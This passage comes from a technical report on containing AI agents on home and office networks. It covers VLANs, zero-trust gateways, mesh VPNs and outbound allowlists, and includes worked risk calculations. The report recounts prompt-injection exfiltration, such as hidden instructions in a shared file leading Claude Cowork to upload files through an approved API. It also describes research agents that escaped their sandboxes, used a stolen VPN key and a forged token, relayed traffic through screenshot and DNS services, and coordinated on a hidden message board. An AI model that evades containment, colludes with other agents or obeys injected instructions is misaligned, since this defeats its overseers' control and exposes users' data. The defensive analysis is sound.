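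Software fixes have been partial. CyberInsider (2026) reports that D-Link released a test version of a partial fix for its M60 router in April but will not fix the model the researchers tested, which it no longer supports. Sophos' *Advisory* (2026), also from April, says that no complete fix exists for its access points. An attacker can send traffic to other devices on both the APX series and the newer AP6 series, but can intercept their traffic only on the APX series. Grandstream's *AirSnitch* (2026), updated in August, recommends safer settings but does not list the affected models.

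### VLAN hopping and flaws in network equipment

*VLAN hopping* is when a device gets traffic onto a VLAN it does not belong to. Whether this is possible depends on how the owner has set up the switch. Some business switches automatically detect whether a port leads to another switch. A hostile computer on such a port could pose as a switch and gain access to every VLAN. The owner can prevent this by turning off automatic detection and assigning the desktop's port to a single VLAN.

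Another form exploits the *native VLAN*, the one VLAN whose traffic travels between switches without a tag. A device on it may be able to send packets into another VLAN by adding a tag, although it normally gets no replies. Keeping every device off the native VLAN prevents this. Both forms are known to be possible on badly configured switches, but that is weaker evidence of danger than the counts from firewalls and Wi-Fi products.

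An intruder can also attack the equipment that enforces the separation. Zero Day Initiative's *D-Link DAP-2622 DDP Set SSID List Missing Authentication Vulnerability* (2023) describes a flaw that let anyone on the local network change a device's Wi-Fi security settings without a password. The researcher reported it in January 2023, and the public advisory, with D-Link's update, followed seven months later. Protecting a device's settings page may not be enough to block this kind of attack, because the flaw was in a separate service. Rule 3 therefore blocks access to everything on the router except two necessary services. If the access point is a separate device, the owner should keep its management address off the agent's VLAN.

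An update can weaken isolation too. In January 2022 a Netgear customer posting as aqa reported that isolated Wi-Fi devices on a business access point could open printers and file shares on the wired network, and called this a security regression. One customer's post is weak evidence about the product, but the check it describes is easy to repeat. After each update, the owner can try to open the file server, camera and router settings from the agent's desktop.

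### What a VLAN cannot restrict

Rule 5 lets the agent use the internet, so the VLAN does not protect the owner's code account, or any email account, online photo library or rented server whose login is stored on the desktop.

An intruder on the desktop may also be able to reach other devices in the house through the internet. Many cameras and file servers keep a connection open to their manufacturer's online service so that the owner can reach them from a phone. If the desktop holds the login for that service, the intruder can use it to open the camera. Rule 5 allows the desktop to connect to the internet, and the camera is already connected to the service, so the firewall permits both connections. The owner can block this path by switching off the camera's remote access or by keeping its online login off the desktop.

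Folders that an online service syncs between computers create a similar path. If the desktop and the work laptop share one, a malicious file that an intruder saves in it on the desktop will also appear on the laptop. Remote-access programs can go further by creating a private network between the computers that run them. If the owner installs one on both the desktop and the laptop, the two may be able to connect as though they were on the same VLAN, unless the program's access rules block the connection.

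## Zero-trust access

A firewall between VLANs allows or blocks a connection based on the networks at its two ends. If the owner lets the agent's VLAN reach the file server, every device on that VLAN can reach it, including one that an intruder controls. A zero-trust design instead checks who is making each request and treats the home network as no safer than the internet.

The analyst John Kindervag coined the term "zero trust" at the research company Forrester, but the idea is older. NIST traces it to work by the US Defense Department and to the Jericho Forum, which in 2004 publicised the limits of trusting a device because of its place on a network. NIST set out the zero-trust design in 2020.

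### Subject, resource and the checks between them

The *subject* is the person or program, such as an agent, that asks for access to a *resource*, such as a database or a printer. A *policy enforcement point*, often a gateway in front of the resource, opens, monitors and closes the connection between the subject and the resource. It acts on instructions from a *policy decision point*.

NIST divides the decision point into two parts. The policy engine compares the request with the rules and approves or refuses it. The policy administrator then carries out the decision by issuing any credential the session needs and configuring the gateway.

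NIST compares the area behind an enforcement point to an airport's boarding area, where everyone who has passed the security checkpoint mixes and counts as trusted. The checkpoint cannot check people again once they are past it, so NIST wants each trusted area to be as small as possible. The trusted area behind a home router is the whole home network, while the area behind a gateway to a single database contains only that database.

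### A request for one database table

Suppose the homeowner runs a small firm from the house, and its database has three tables: invoices, customers and payroll. The agent on the desktop needs to read the invoices to write a monthly summary. The database accepts connections only from a zero-trust gateway. The request could go as follows, based on NIST's design and the six steps in CISA's *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust Part One* (2025):

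1. Software on the desktop sends the gateway a request to read the invoices table. It proves the agent's identity with one private key and the desktop's identity with another.
2. The gateway passes the request to the decision point, along with the two identities and details such as the time.
3. The policy engine finds the rule that applies. This agent may read the invoices from this desktop between 8am and 6pm, if the desktop has its latest security updates.
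4. The engine looks up whether the desktop has those updates, then approves or refuses the request and logs the decision.
5. If the engine approves, the policy administrator creates a credential that expires after 15 minutes and tells the gateway to open the connection.
6. The gateway lets the agent read the table. It closes the connection after 15 minutes, or earlier if the desktop fails a later check.

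The hours and the 15-minute limit are only examples. NIST does say that permission to use one resource should never automatically extend to another, so a request for the payroll table would start again at step 1.

| Attempt | Result |
|---|---|
| An intruder on the camera tries to open the database | Refused, because the camera has no approved identity |
| An intruder copies the session credential to another computer | Refused, if the credential works only with the desktop's key |
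| An intruder on the desktop asks for the payroll table as the agent | Refused, because no rule allows it |
| An intruder on the desktop asks for the invoices as the agent | Allowed |

On a flat network, an intruder on the camera could open the database's login page, guess passwords and try to exploit flaws in the database software. With the gateway in place, the intruder can directly reach only the gateway, although its software may have flaws too.

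A network gateway that cannot parse database queries can only allow or refuse access to the whole database. Limiting the agent to the invoices table therefore requires either a gateway that can parse queries or a database account that can read only that table.

### Access to one application at a time

Companies often buy this design as *zero-trust network access* (ZTNA), a replacement for the traditional VPN. A VPN commonly gives a remote computer access to much of the internal network, while ZTNA connects it only to the applications its user may open. NIST describes several ways to arrange this:

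- **Software on every device and a gateway in front of every resource.** This gives the tightest control, but suits organisations that manage all their own devices.
- **One gateway in front of a group of resources.** This can protect old systems that cannot work with a gateway of their own. However, users may be able to see resources in the group that they have no right to open.
- **A web portal.** Users do not have to install anything, but the organisation learns little about their devices and can inspect them only while they are connected.
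- **Approved applications in a sandbox.** Each runs in a VM or container, and the gateway refuses requests from any other program on the same computer.

The sandbox arrangement suits an agent that already runs in a VM. If the owner stores the agent's private key only inside the VM, malware in the desktop's browser lacks the key it needs to request the invoices from the gateway. Malware that controls the whole desktop could probably still copy the key from the VM's disk, and a prompt injection takes effect inside the VM, where the key is available.

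### Microsegmentation

Microsegmentation puts checks between machines that would otherwise share a network. In its older form, an administrator divides the network into small zones and writes fixed rules based on addresses. In the zero-trust form that CISA recommends, the rules also depend on the user, the device and the circumstances. An employee on a known company laptop during working hours might get more access than the same employee on an unknown device abroad at night.

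Network equipment, software on each computer, and the systems that run containers and VMs can all enforce these rules. Software on a laptop keeps enforcing them when the laptop leaves the building, but CISA warns that such software may not run on appliances, smart devices, industrial equipment or old systems.

This gap matters in the flat home with 12 devices. Suppose the owner sets up firewalls on the laptops, phones, tablet and file server to block all connections from the desktop, except those for saving files on the server. The server cannot open connections to other devices. The camera, printer, television, streaming box and photo frame cannot run a suitable firewall, so the desktop can still contact all five. Including the server, the desktop can reach six of the 11 other devices, an exposure ratio of 55%. If the owner also moves those five to a VLAN that the desktop cannot reach, the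 ratio falls to one in 11, or 9%.

CISA advises organisations to divide a network in stages. They choose a group of resources, find out what it depends on, write the rules and test them before enforcing them. A test can report connections that break the rules without blocking them, so the organisation can find any it forgot. A one-month test could still miss a connection that the accounts department uses once a year. An administrator who allows all the traffic seen during the test may also approve connections that an intruder is already using.

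### Mesh VPNs for a household or small firm

Few households would run a separate policy engine, but many could run a *mesh VPN*, such as Tailscale or NetBird. This is an encrypted private network in which devices normally connect directly to each other, not through a central gateway. Each device creates its own private key and sends the matching public key to a coordination server, which the supplier usually runs. The server sends each device a list of the other devices in the network and the connections the owner's rules allow. The software on each device enforces those rules.

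In NIST's terms, the coordination server does much of the work of the decision point, and the devices are the enforcement points. The owner could write three rules:

| From | To | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's desktop | File server | Saving files only |
| Owner's laptop | Agent's desktop | Remote login |
| Owner's laptop and phone | File server | All its services |

The mesh blocks all other connections, so the desktop cannot connect to the laptop through it. This works only if the owner removes any default rule that lets every device contact every other, which some products include to make setup easier.

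The rules cover only traffic inside the mesh. The file server also has an ordinary address on the home network, which the desktop can use to bypass the mesh. The owner therefore needs either a firewall on the server that accepts connections only through the mesh or a VLAN rule that blocks the ordinary route.

The camera and printer usually cannot run the mesh software. Many products let another computer relay traffic to them, but a rule that opens the relay to the whole home network would undo the separation.

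Mesh products often identify a device by the account that added it. If the owner adds the desktop with a personal account, a rule for "my devices" will also apply to the agent. The desktop needs its own label and rules. It should not store the login for the mesh's settings, because an intruder could use that login to rewrite the rules.

### Stolen credentials and new devices

An attacker who has a human resources employee's credentials and work computer passes every check in the database example and, as NIST notes, can still open the employee database. NIST expects zero trust to keep this attacker out of resources that the employee could not use, and to help detect unusual requests. This expectation follows from the design of zero trust, but is not a measurement of how often it works.

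Requiring a second login step makes stolen passwords less useful, unless the software that enforces it has a flaw. In *Exploited SonicWall SSL-VPN flaw lets attackers bypass SAML-enforced MFA (CVE-2026-19868)*, Zorz (2026) reports that attackers were exploiting a flaw in SonicWall's VPN that may let someone with valid credentials skip the second step. Zero-trust gateways depend on the same kind of login.

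An intruder can also enrol a new device instead of stealing one that is already enrolled. In July, OpenAI's agents used a stolen VPN key to add a machine they controlled to Hugging Face's private network. The machine then had its own valid identity, so a rule that accepts any enrolled device would not keep it out.

An older weakness in a product from the security company Netskope shows why owners must be able to revoke enrolment keys. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2024-7401* (2024), Netskope's software enrolled devices using a fixed key for each customer. Someone with a leaked key could enrol a device and impersonate a user, and the customer could not replace or revoke the key.

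The owner of a mesh VPN can reduce this risk by using single-use enrolment keys that expire within an hour and deleting them after use. Many products can also block a new device until a person approves it. Households rarely add devices, so one approval a month is much less likely to cause fatigue than an agent's constant requests.

### Flaws in the gateway and its controller

At the DEF CON conference in August 2025, researchers from the security company AmberWolf presented flaws in zero-trust products from Zscaler, Netskope and Check Point. In *Zero Trust, Total Bust* (2025), Cash and Warren describe ways to bypass logins and device checks, including by faking a computer's hardware identity. They could also gain higher permissions on a computer that ran the products' software, and run code on computers that connected to a malicious server.

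Forrester's *Is Zero Trust Canceled?* adds that the researchers worked for seven months and also reached a server that held customers' logs and login material. It describes the flaws as a kind regularly found in other software. They matter more in a zero-trust product because it controls access to many resources, and one flaw can expose them all.

In the same week as the talk, WA SOC's *Zscaler Critical Vulnerability* (2025), an alert from the Western Australian government's security centre, rated one Zscaler flaw 9.6 out of 10 for severity. Zscaler's login server did not properly check the digital signature on a message confirming a user's identity. The centre had received no reports of attacks on the state government's networks. A similar failure occurred in June 2026, when one of OpenAI's agents sent Artifactory a forged token with an invalid signature, and Artifactory accepted it and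 returned a valid administrator token.

Attackers have since exploited flaws in other products that control access:

| Product | Role | What the flaw allowed | Exploitation reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| FortiClient EMS | Manages security software on a company's computers | Running code on the management server without a login | April 2026 |
| VeloCloud Orchestrator | Manages the network links between a company's sites | Full operator rights for any logged-in user | October 2026 |
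| Ivanti Connect Secure | VPN gateway | A hidden foothold on the gateway, using three flaws together | October 2026 |

The FortiClient server is the closest of the three to a zero-trust decision point. In Fortinet's zero-trust design, it supplies the device information that gateways use to decide who gets access. CSA Singapore's *Active Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in FortiClient EMS* warns that an attacker could take over the whole server. Paganini (2026), in *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in Fortinet FortiClient EMS*, reports that attackers were already using the flaw when Fortinet released its fix.

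CISA lists products like VeloCloud among the tools for dividing networks. The Hacker News' *Arista Warns of Critical VeloCloud SQL Injection Zero-Day Exploited in Attacks* (2026) describes how an ordinary login was enough to gain full control of VeloCloud. An intruder with that control may be able to change the divisions it enforces.

In the Ivanti case, after compromising a gateway, attackers stole credentials and searched the victim's central account database for administrator passwords and the keys to encrypted disks, according to Zorz's *CISA to federal agencies* (2026). The security company Volexity, which discovered the attack, has high confidence that they were preparing for lateral movement. Defenders interrupted them, so their final aim is unknown.

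Ivanti's product is a VPN, the kind of gateway that zero trust is meant to replace, so the case is partly an argument for replacing it, but also a warning about any gateway exposed to the internet.

In an invented example, a firm has ten applications, each with a 2% chance per year that an intruder breaks through its login. If the break-ins are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. The firm then replaces the ten logins with one gateway that has the same 2% chance of a break-in. The chance of any break-in falls from 18% to 2%, but a break-in now exposes all ten applications. The expected number of exposed applications is 0.2 per year in both cases.

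The firm is much safer if it keeps the ten logins behind the gateway. An intruder must then defeat both the gateway and an application's login, so the chance of losing at least one application is about 2% × 18%, or 0.4%. The benefit is smaller if the same stolen credential opens both, or if the gateway attracts more attacks than an ordinary application.

Forrester similarly argues that the flaws in the three products do not discredit zero trust, because the design calls for several controls that can each limit the damage when another fails. A company that relies on a single product has not followed the design. This is a fair defense of the principle, but Forrester sells advice on zero trust, and buyers still have to rely on real products.

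Forrester also points out that Zscaler fixed the flaw on the day AmberWolf reported it, although the flaw briefly returned several days later. A cloud supplier can repair its service for all customers at once, while each owner of a physical gateway has to install an update. Until the supplier makes the repair, however, the flaw exposes all its customers. Forrester accepts that AmberWolf's research showed that breaking into thousands of companies would have been possible, although AmberWolf did not do so.

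The decision point can also fail without an attack. NIST warns that a fault at a cloud provider could stop a whole organisation from working if nobody can reach the policy engine. The homeowner should keep a way to open the file server during an outage, such as a keyboard and screen connected directly to it.

### Evidence from surveys, models and attacks

Surveys show that security staff value microsegmentation, but they don't measure how well it works. SecurityInformed (2025) reports that 96% of respondents in a survey by Enterprise Management Associates called it extremely or very important for defence. The article promotes Zero Networks, which sells a microsegmentation product.

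*What to Expect When Starting Out With Microsegmentation* (Swartz, 2025), written by an employee of the microsegmentation company Illumio, quotes an older forecast by the research company Gartner that 60% of enterprises working towards zero trust would use more than one form of microsegmentation by 2026, up from less than 5% in 2023. The forecast doesn't cover other enterprises or measure how much of each network the rules cover. Even if it came true, a company could use two forms and still leave most of its servers on a flat network.

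Models come closer to measuring protection. Basta and colleagues also report that microsegmentation doubled the length of the chain an attacker would have to follow to reach a target, and that it cut the number of ways to exploit the network's vulnerabilities by 99%.

The researchers calculated these results from firewall rules and a vulnerability scan, not from test attacks on the networks. They had a scan for only one of the two organisations, so the 99% figure applies only to that one. One of the four researchers works for ditno, another seller of microsegmentation. The rules did not fix the vulnerabilities, and an intruder may need only one of the remaining 1% of routes.

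AmberWolf carried out real attacks, but on products rather than an organisation with several layers of defence. In CISA's 2022 test, described earlier, the testers attacked such an organisation, and a second login step kept them out of one sensitive system. This supports checking identity at the resource, although one blocked login is not enough to tell how a full zero-trust design would perform.

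A better test would give the attackers the agent's computer and its valid keys, then compare what they reached with what the rules were supposed to allow. The homeowner can run a small version by logging in to the desktop as the agent, requesting the payroll table, and trying to open the database without going through the gateway.

### Whose identity an agent carries

In the database example, the agent had its own identity. In practice, an agent often uses its owner's login, so the decision point cannot distinguish the agent's requests from the owner's. The agent can then change the payroll table if its owner has permission to do so.

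Agents can also share an identity. OpenAI's agents did not need a software flaw to start their message board, because many of them had the same valid Artifactory credential. The credential did not show which agent had sent a request.

Giving each agent its own identity has the same advantages as the separate accounts described earlier. An agent that works for several people also needs to show whom it is acting for. Otherwise an employee who cannot open the payroll table could ask the agent to open it instead. A safe rule would permit only what the person, the agent and the task all allow:

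allowed = P(person) ∩ P(agent) ∩ P(task)

P is a set of permissions, and ∩ means "only what is in both sets". If the owner can read and change all three tables, the agent can read invoices and customers, and the task needs only invoices, then the result is permission to read invoices.

Limiting an agent's access to what its task requires helps only if someone other than the agent defines the task. If the agent states its own task, a prompt injection can change that statement, and the agent is then limited only to what both it and its user are allowed to do.

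NIST anticipated part of this problem in 2020, when it discussed software agents that help manage a zero-trust system. It called the question of how these agents should prove their identity "an open issue". It warned that an agent might face weaker checks than a person, such as an API key instead of a second login step, and that an attacker might trick it into acting on the attacker's behalf.

Giving an agent its own identity does not make it possible to detect that the agent has been misled. Suppose a customer's email contains a hidden instruction to collect every invoice. The decision point receives a request from the right agent, on the right computer, during working hours, for a table that the agent may read. It does not receive the email, and nothing in the request shows that a stranger wrote the instruction.

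An unusually large data request may reveal an attack, such as when an agent that usually reads 20 invoices requests 10,000. A rule could limit the agent to 50 invoices a day, but an attacker who requests 20 a day would stay within the limit.

Automatic detection of unusual requests can also produce too many false alarms. Suppose an agent makes 2,000 legitimate requests a day, and the detector wrongly flags 0.5% of them. The owner gets ten false alarms a day, or about 300 a month. If an attacker misleads the agent once a month and the detector catches it, the owner has to find one real alarm among about 301. This is harder when the agent has a wide range of tasks, because more of its legitimate requests will look unusual.

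Permissions that are safe separately can also cause harm together. The agent may need to read invoices and email customers, with one gateway controlling access to the database and another controlling the email account. If the hidden instruction came from a customer's address, the agent could send that customer everyone else's invoices without breaking either gateway's rules.

The owner could give the two jobs to separate agents, so that the one that reads customers' email cannot open the database. This works only if the email agent cannot pass the hidden instruction to the database agent and get the invoices back. A shared folder would be enough to let it do both, as the package service was for OpenAI's agents.

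## Outbound connections and shared services

The firewall rules for the agent's VLAN let the desktop contact anything on the internet, so an intruder who cannot reach the file server or escape from a VM can still send out whatever the agent can read. *Egress control* restricts which outside destinations a machine may contact and, in stricter forms, what it may send them.

An agent that is allowed to read invoices and use the internet can send those invoices out of the home network, even when a VM, a VLAN and a zero-trust gateway are all working correctly. The sandboxes in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) have a separate component for network rules, which works the same way whether the agent runs in gVisor or in a microVM.

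Commands can also arrive through a permitted connection. OpenAI's agents controlled Hugging Face's workers this way, using a public dataset. According to OpenAI, a script on the workers fetched a command file from the dataset every five seconds, so nobody had to connect to the workers from outside.

### Checks on addresses, names and requests

An *allowlist* is a list of permitted destinations. A firewall or a proxy (a program that relays the agent's traffic) can enforce it by refusing connections to any other destination. The check can work at three levels.

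| Level | What it checks | What it cannot tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Address | The numeric address of the destination | Different websites that share an address |
| Name | The name of the site, such as github.com | Different accounts and functions on the same site |
| Request | The page, the type of request and the login it carries | Proper and improper use of the same account and function |

Rules based on addresses work well on a home network, where the owner controls the addresses. They work badly for outside services, whose addresses change, so *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) recommends rules based on names for those services.

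By default, the proxy in Anthropic's sandbox software checks the site name that the program inside the sandbox supplies, and does not look inside the encrypted connection. A hostile program may therefore be able to give an approved name and then reach a different site that the same hosting company serves.

To check whole requests, a proxy has to decrypt the traffic, inspect it and encrypt it again. The agent's programs accept this only if the owner installs the proxy's certificate. Some programs ignore proxy settings, so a firewall also has to block connections that bypass the proxy. Inspecting whole requests allows much finer rules. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, describes a proxy with rules on the site, the path and the type of request. For machine-learning tasks, it allows Python packages and model downloads but blocks datasets from Hugging Face.

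OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a simpler rule for the cloud version of Codex. The owner can limit the agent to request types that normally only read a page, which blocks ordinary uploads. But the page address in such a request can still carry data, and OpenAI's report on the July incident gives an example of agents passing messages to each other that way.

Suppose the owner's allowlist includes the site that hosts the owner's code. A name check stops a hijacked agent from sending the tax records to an unknown website, but not from uploading them to a stranger's account on the code site. A request check that allows uploads only to the owner's repositories can stop that too. But if one of those repositories is public, the agent could publish the tax records there, and the request would pass every check on its destination and login.

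### Files that left through an approved address

Anthropic released Claude Cowork with an allowlist. Two days later, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed how to get around it. Willison described the attack on 14 January 2026.

The allowlist had to include Anthropic's API, because Cowork cannot work without it. In the folder that the user shares with Cowork, PromptArmor put a file containing hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and used the key to upload them to the attacker's account through Anthropic's API. The proxy checked the destination and allowed the upload because the API was on the allowlist. Anthropic says the sandbox "worked perfectly" and the data was still exfiltrated.

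An allowlist would have stopped the February test of Claude Code, which used an unapproved address, but not the Cowork attack, because the approved and malicious uploads went to the same address.

Anthropic's fix is a second proxy, inside the VM, that intercepts traffic to the API and passes only requests that carry the token issued to that VM. It therefore rejects requests that use an attacker's key. It also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere. The proxy runs inside the VM because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer.

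An intruder who gained administrator rights inside the VM, as researchers did in July, might switch off or bypass a proxy that runs there. The fix also covers only Anthropic's API, so any other site on the allowlist that accepts uploads needs its own check.

### What an approved destination permits

Anthropic's engineers now describe an allowlist as a "capability grant" instead of a filter on destinations. Allowing a site permits every function that the agent can reach there, including those the owner has never used.

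Allowing a broad site gives an agent the most access. Anthropic and Docker both warn that an agent allowed to reach github.com could send data out through it, since anyone can open an account and store files there. The ready-made list of allowed sites for Codex's cloud tasks includes github.com, google.com and azure.com. An agent's supplier may also require access to some destinations. GitHub's firewall for its Copilot agent always allows the GitHub addresses that Copilot uses, and Cowork has to allow Anthropic's API.

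Some sites fetch other pages for their users, so they act as relays. OpenAI's agents used a public screenshot service as a relay. The service's browser contacted other sites and returned their responses as an image, and the agents recovered the data from the image. An owner who approves such a site for taking screenshots also gives agents access to much of the web through it.

### Transitive paths

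The shared file server in the divided home created a transitive path, but an intruder had to take over the server to use it. Many services provide such a path without being taken over. If the rules block machine A from contacting C but let A contact B and B contact C, A can still reach C whenever it can make B send a request or pass on a message.

In the July intrusion, agents in OpenAI's research containers reached the internet through the package service Artifactory. Agents had first used this path six weeks earlier, on 26 May. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed some of the forbidden access at about that time.

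The agents also used Artifactory as a message board, which connected their containers to each other. After OpenAI rebuilt the service, the agents restarted the board by putting messages in folder names. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the board between 7 and 13 July. The figure of roughly 700 given earlier comes from InfoQ, which may have counted involvement differently.

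A shared store can spread malicious software as well as messages. In July an agent got Artifactory to save content from an outside account under the name of a trusted container image. Any machine that later requested the image could have received and run the agent's version, but OpenAI found no evidence that any did.

### Shared services in homes and offices

Ordinary networks have many services in the same position as Artifactory.

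| Service | Indirect path it can open | How to narrow it |
|---|---|---|
| Update or package cache | Sends requests to the internet for the agent, or gives altered software to other machines | Let it fetch only from fixed sources, and give the agent no right to write |
| DNS server, which looks up the addresses of sites | Carries data out inside the names that the agent looks up | Answer only for approved names |
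| File server | Passes altered files to computers that open them | Give the agent a separate folder |
| Chat system | Passes text to people outside the firm, or to other agents that may obey it | Let the agent post only where no other agent reads |
| Code repository | Holds commands for a hijacked machine, or starts automatic jobs that run the agent's code elsewhere | Allow only the owner's repositories, and protect the settings for automatic jobs |

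Some offices run their own copy of Artifactory. JFrog, which makes it, has fixed the flaws that OpenAI reported, but these offices have to install the update themselves. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) warns of reports that attackers are exploiting an Artifactory flaw, which CISA added to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 2 September.

DNS is easy to overlook because almost every program needs it. A DNS server normally forwards an unfamiliar name to a server that the name's owner chooses, so an attacker who owns the name can receive data as part of it. BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026) describes this gap in an agent sandbox that Amazon had advertised as completely isolated. Amazon has since repaired the sandbox. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden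 Outbound Channel* (2026) reports a hidden way out of ChatGPT's code environment.

The rules for the agent's VLAN have the same gap because rule 2 lets the desktop look up names through the router. Deleting rule 5, which allows internet access, would not close the gap. Anthropic's deployment guide suggests a container with no network connection except a local link to a proxy outside the container. A program in that container cannot look up names directly, and the proxy contacts only approved sites.

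### OpenAI's redesign

On 20 July OpenAI required all its research containers to run inside microVMs and at first blocked all their outbound traffic. It also cut off their access to Artifactory and later removed the service from that environment.

OpenAI's permanent design bars high-risk work from accessing the internet, directly or through other systems, except for a cached internet service that some tasks need. Untrusted code must run in VM-based sandboxes, with network controls at the sandbox and an independent set around the whole cluster of machines. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can still reach, and adding controls to stop a compromised machine from changing its own network limits.

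The outer layer matters if an agent takes over its virtual machine, as one did in July, because the agent may be able to change any network rule inside that machine. OpenAI's outer controls held that time, but they allowed traffic to Artifactory.

Two layers are therefore little use against a destination that both allow. Suppose, with invented figures, that each layer has a 1% chance of failing in a year and that the failures are independent. The chance that both fail is then 0.01%. If both layers also allow a package service that has a 1% chance of an exploitable flaw, the chance of a way out rises to about 1%, almost all of it from the service. Removing the service would reduce the risk far more than adding a third layer with the same exception.

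The cached internet service is such an exception. In May, agents used an earlier web cache to write to Hugging Face with leaked tokens and set up a relay there, although OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July intrusion. The new service needs to refuse requests to write to outside sites, because they can be used to send data out.

### What the restrictions cost

OpenAI reports "significant cost and delays to frontier research" in its plan. It paused some training for two weeks after the incident and restarted its large paused run on 28 August. It also used the time for monitoring and alignment work, so the delay can't be attributed to network isolation alone.

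*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurement for coding agents. The researchers work at Accomplish AI, which demonstrated the Cowork escape. They tested 12 agents on 89 command-line tasks under three sets of rules. The first had no restrictions, and the second removed administrator rights. The third also limited the agents to 205 approved domains, made most folders read-only and tightened permissions further.

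Under the strictest rules, every agent's success rate fell, by between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by between 16% and 167%. Grok 4.5 lost the fewest points but had the largest rise in cost. Claude Sonnet 5 lost the most points, but its cost rose by only 21%.

Much of this loss had little to do with the network. On the 82 tasks that remained possible under the strictest rules, the average success rate was 72.5% with no restrictions, 66.9% without administrator rights and 65.1% under the strictest rules. The step that introduced the allowlist therefore lowered the success rate by 1.8 points, and it also changed the file and permission rules. Of the seven tasks that became impossible, six required writing to a protected folder, and only one was impossible because of the network rules alone.

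The allowlist probably had a larger effect on cost. Agents met a network refusal in 500 of the 2,051 runs with complete records, more than for any other restriction, and those 500 runs averaged 10.5 refusals each. The agents seldom gave up. In most runs of one task, they could not reach the usual source of a statistics package, so they tried others until they found the package in an approved Ubuntu repository. In a closer study of two tasks, the median cost roughly tripled, mainly because one agent rebuilt blocked tools or found substitute data.

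These workarounds were legitimate, but they show how much a broad list permits. The list excluded Hugging Face's site, yet the researchers solved one task by downloading the same model files from Amazon's storage service, which was on the list. Anyone can rent space there, so a hijacked agent could probably have sent files out by the same route. Davidovich and colleagues measured only how much the restrictions hindered the tasks, not how well they protected against attacks, and a narrower list would have hindered the tasks more. The tasks included no email or general web research, which may require sites that nobody can list in advance.

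An owner can avoid some of the drawbacks of restricting internet access by applying the restrictions after set-up. Codex's cloud service gives set-up programs full internet access, then switches it off by default before the agent starts. The proxy in *Avalon-M1* can make a similar change, and it closes every connection opened under the old rules before the agent's first command. Its trial mode records requests that the rules would refuse, without blocking them. When the proxy does refuse a request, it returns the reason, whereas agents in the Accomplish AI tests received only an error with no explanation. An agent that knows which sites it may use might waste fewer attempts, although the study did not test this.

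## Comparing the designs in a home and an office

A VM, a VLAN and zero-trust access protect against different attacks, so an owner needs to know which attack paths each one blocks before choosing between them or combining them.

### Which paths each design blocks

The table covers the case where an intruder fully controls the agent and each design works as its owner intended. The VM has an ordinary network connection. The agent is alone on its VLAN, under the seven firewall rules given earlier. The zero-trust gateway protects the owner's database and file server.

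| Attack path | VM | VLAN | Zero trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking over the host computer | Blocked | Untouched | Untouched |
| Contacting other local devices | Untouched | Blocked | Partly blocked |
| Reusing a stored secret | Partly blocked | Partly blocked | Partly blocked |
| Misusing a connected cloud account | Untouched | Untouched | Partly blocked |
| Sending data out by an approved route | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |

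Zero trust only partly blocks contact with local devices because a camera or printer usually can't run the software that enforces the rules. It limits misuse of a cloud account only if the service lets the owner set narrow permissions for the agent.

Each design blocks a different part of the third path. A VM hides the secrets stored outside it from the intruder, a VLAN rule keeps the desktop from reaching the file server even with the correct password, and a zero-trust gateway can refuse a correct password from an unknown device. If an owner combines all three, the intruder gets only the secrets inside the VM, which work only for services the agent is already allowed to use.

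None of the designs closes the last path, so the owner has to check whole outgoing requests or keep the tax records away from the agent.

### Failure figures that do not share a scale

The table shows what each design does when it works. The published failure figures cannot be used to rank the designs because they measure such different things.

| Design | Example of a published figure | What it counts |
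|---|---|---|
| VM | 47 previously unknown flaws at a 2026 contest | Flaws in all the contest's products, including some that are not VMs |
| Guest Wi-Fi | Isolation failed on 7 of 11 products | Products in a laboratory |
| Microsegmentation | 33% of organisations say they have fully implemented it, along with larger zones | Survey answers |
| Zero trust | A second login step kept CISA's testers out of one system | One event in one red-team test |

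The 33% comes from Cisco's *Segmentation report*, a survey by a company that sells segmentation products. Separately, 76% of respondents said they had mostly or fully divided their networks into large zones, and 73% said they had mostly or fully implemented microsegmentation. These answers describe how much work organisations believe they have done, not whether an intruder could get through.

Seven of the 11 routers (64%) had the weakness, but this doesn't mean that guest Wi-Fi stops 36% of intruders. A home has one router, which either has the weakness or does not, and the figure doesn't account for how many intruders would try to exploit it. The number of VM flaws is a count without a total, so it can't be turned into a rate. To compare the designs fairly, researchers would have to give the same attackers the same amount of time against each one and count how often they got through.

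Dube (2026), in *Why network segmentation projects fail*, surveyed 400 US network security practitioners about failed projects only, so the survey doesn't measure how often projects fail. Respondents rated 12 possible causes from 1 to 5, and all the averages fell between 3.8 and 4.2. Fear of disrupting the business scored highest by a small margin.

Some comparisons don't require failure rates. A layout that leaves open only some of another's paths, and adds no weakness of its own, is at least as safe against the same intruder. This rule settles several of the choices below.

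### How much a second layer adds

Owners often combine designs so that an intruder has to defeat more than one. This helps less if the designs fail for the same reasons. All the percentages in this calculation are invented.

If each of two layers fails to stop 5% of intruders, and the failures are independent, then 0.25% of intruders (5% × 5%), or one in 400, get past both.

Now suppose that a fifth of each layer's 5% failure rate comes from a cause that defeats both layers at once. Because of this shared cause, 1% of intruders get past both layers. Each layer also fails independently against another 4%, so both layers fail against about 1% + (4% × 4%) = 1.16% of intruders, or one in 86. This is almost five times the risk found by treating all failures as independent.

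If *p* is each layer's failure rate, β is the fraction of failures with a shared cause and *n* is the number of layers, then

P(all layers fail) ≈ β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)ⁿ

| Fraction of failures with a shared cause | Two layers fail | Three layers fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| One tenth | 0.70% | 0.51% |
| One fifth | 1.16% | 1.01% |
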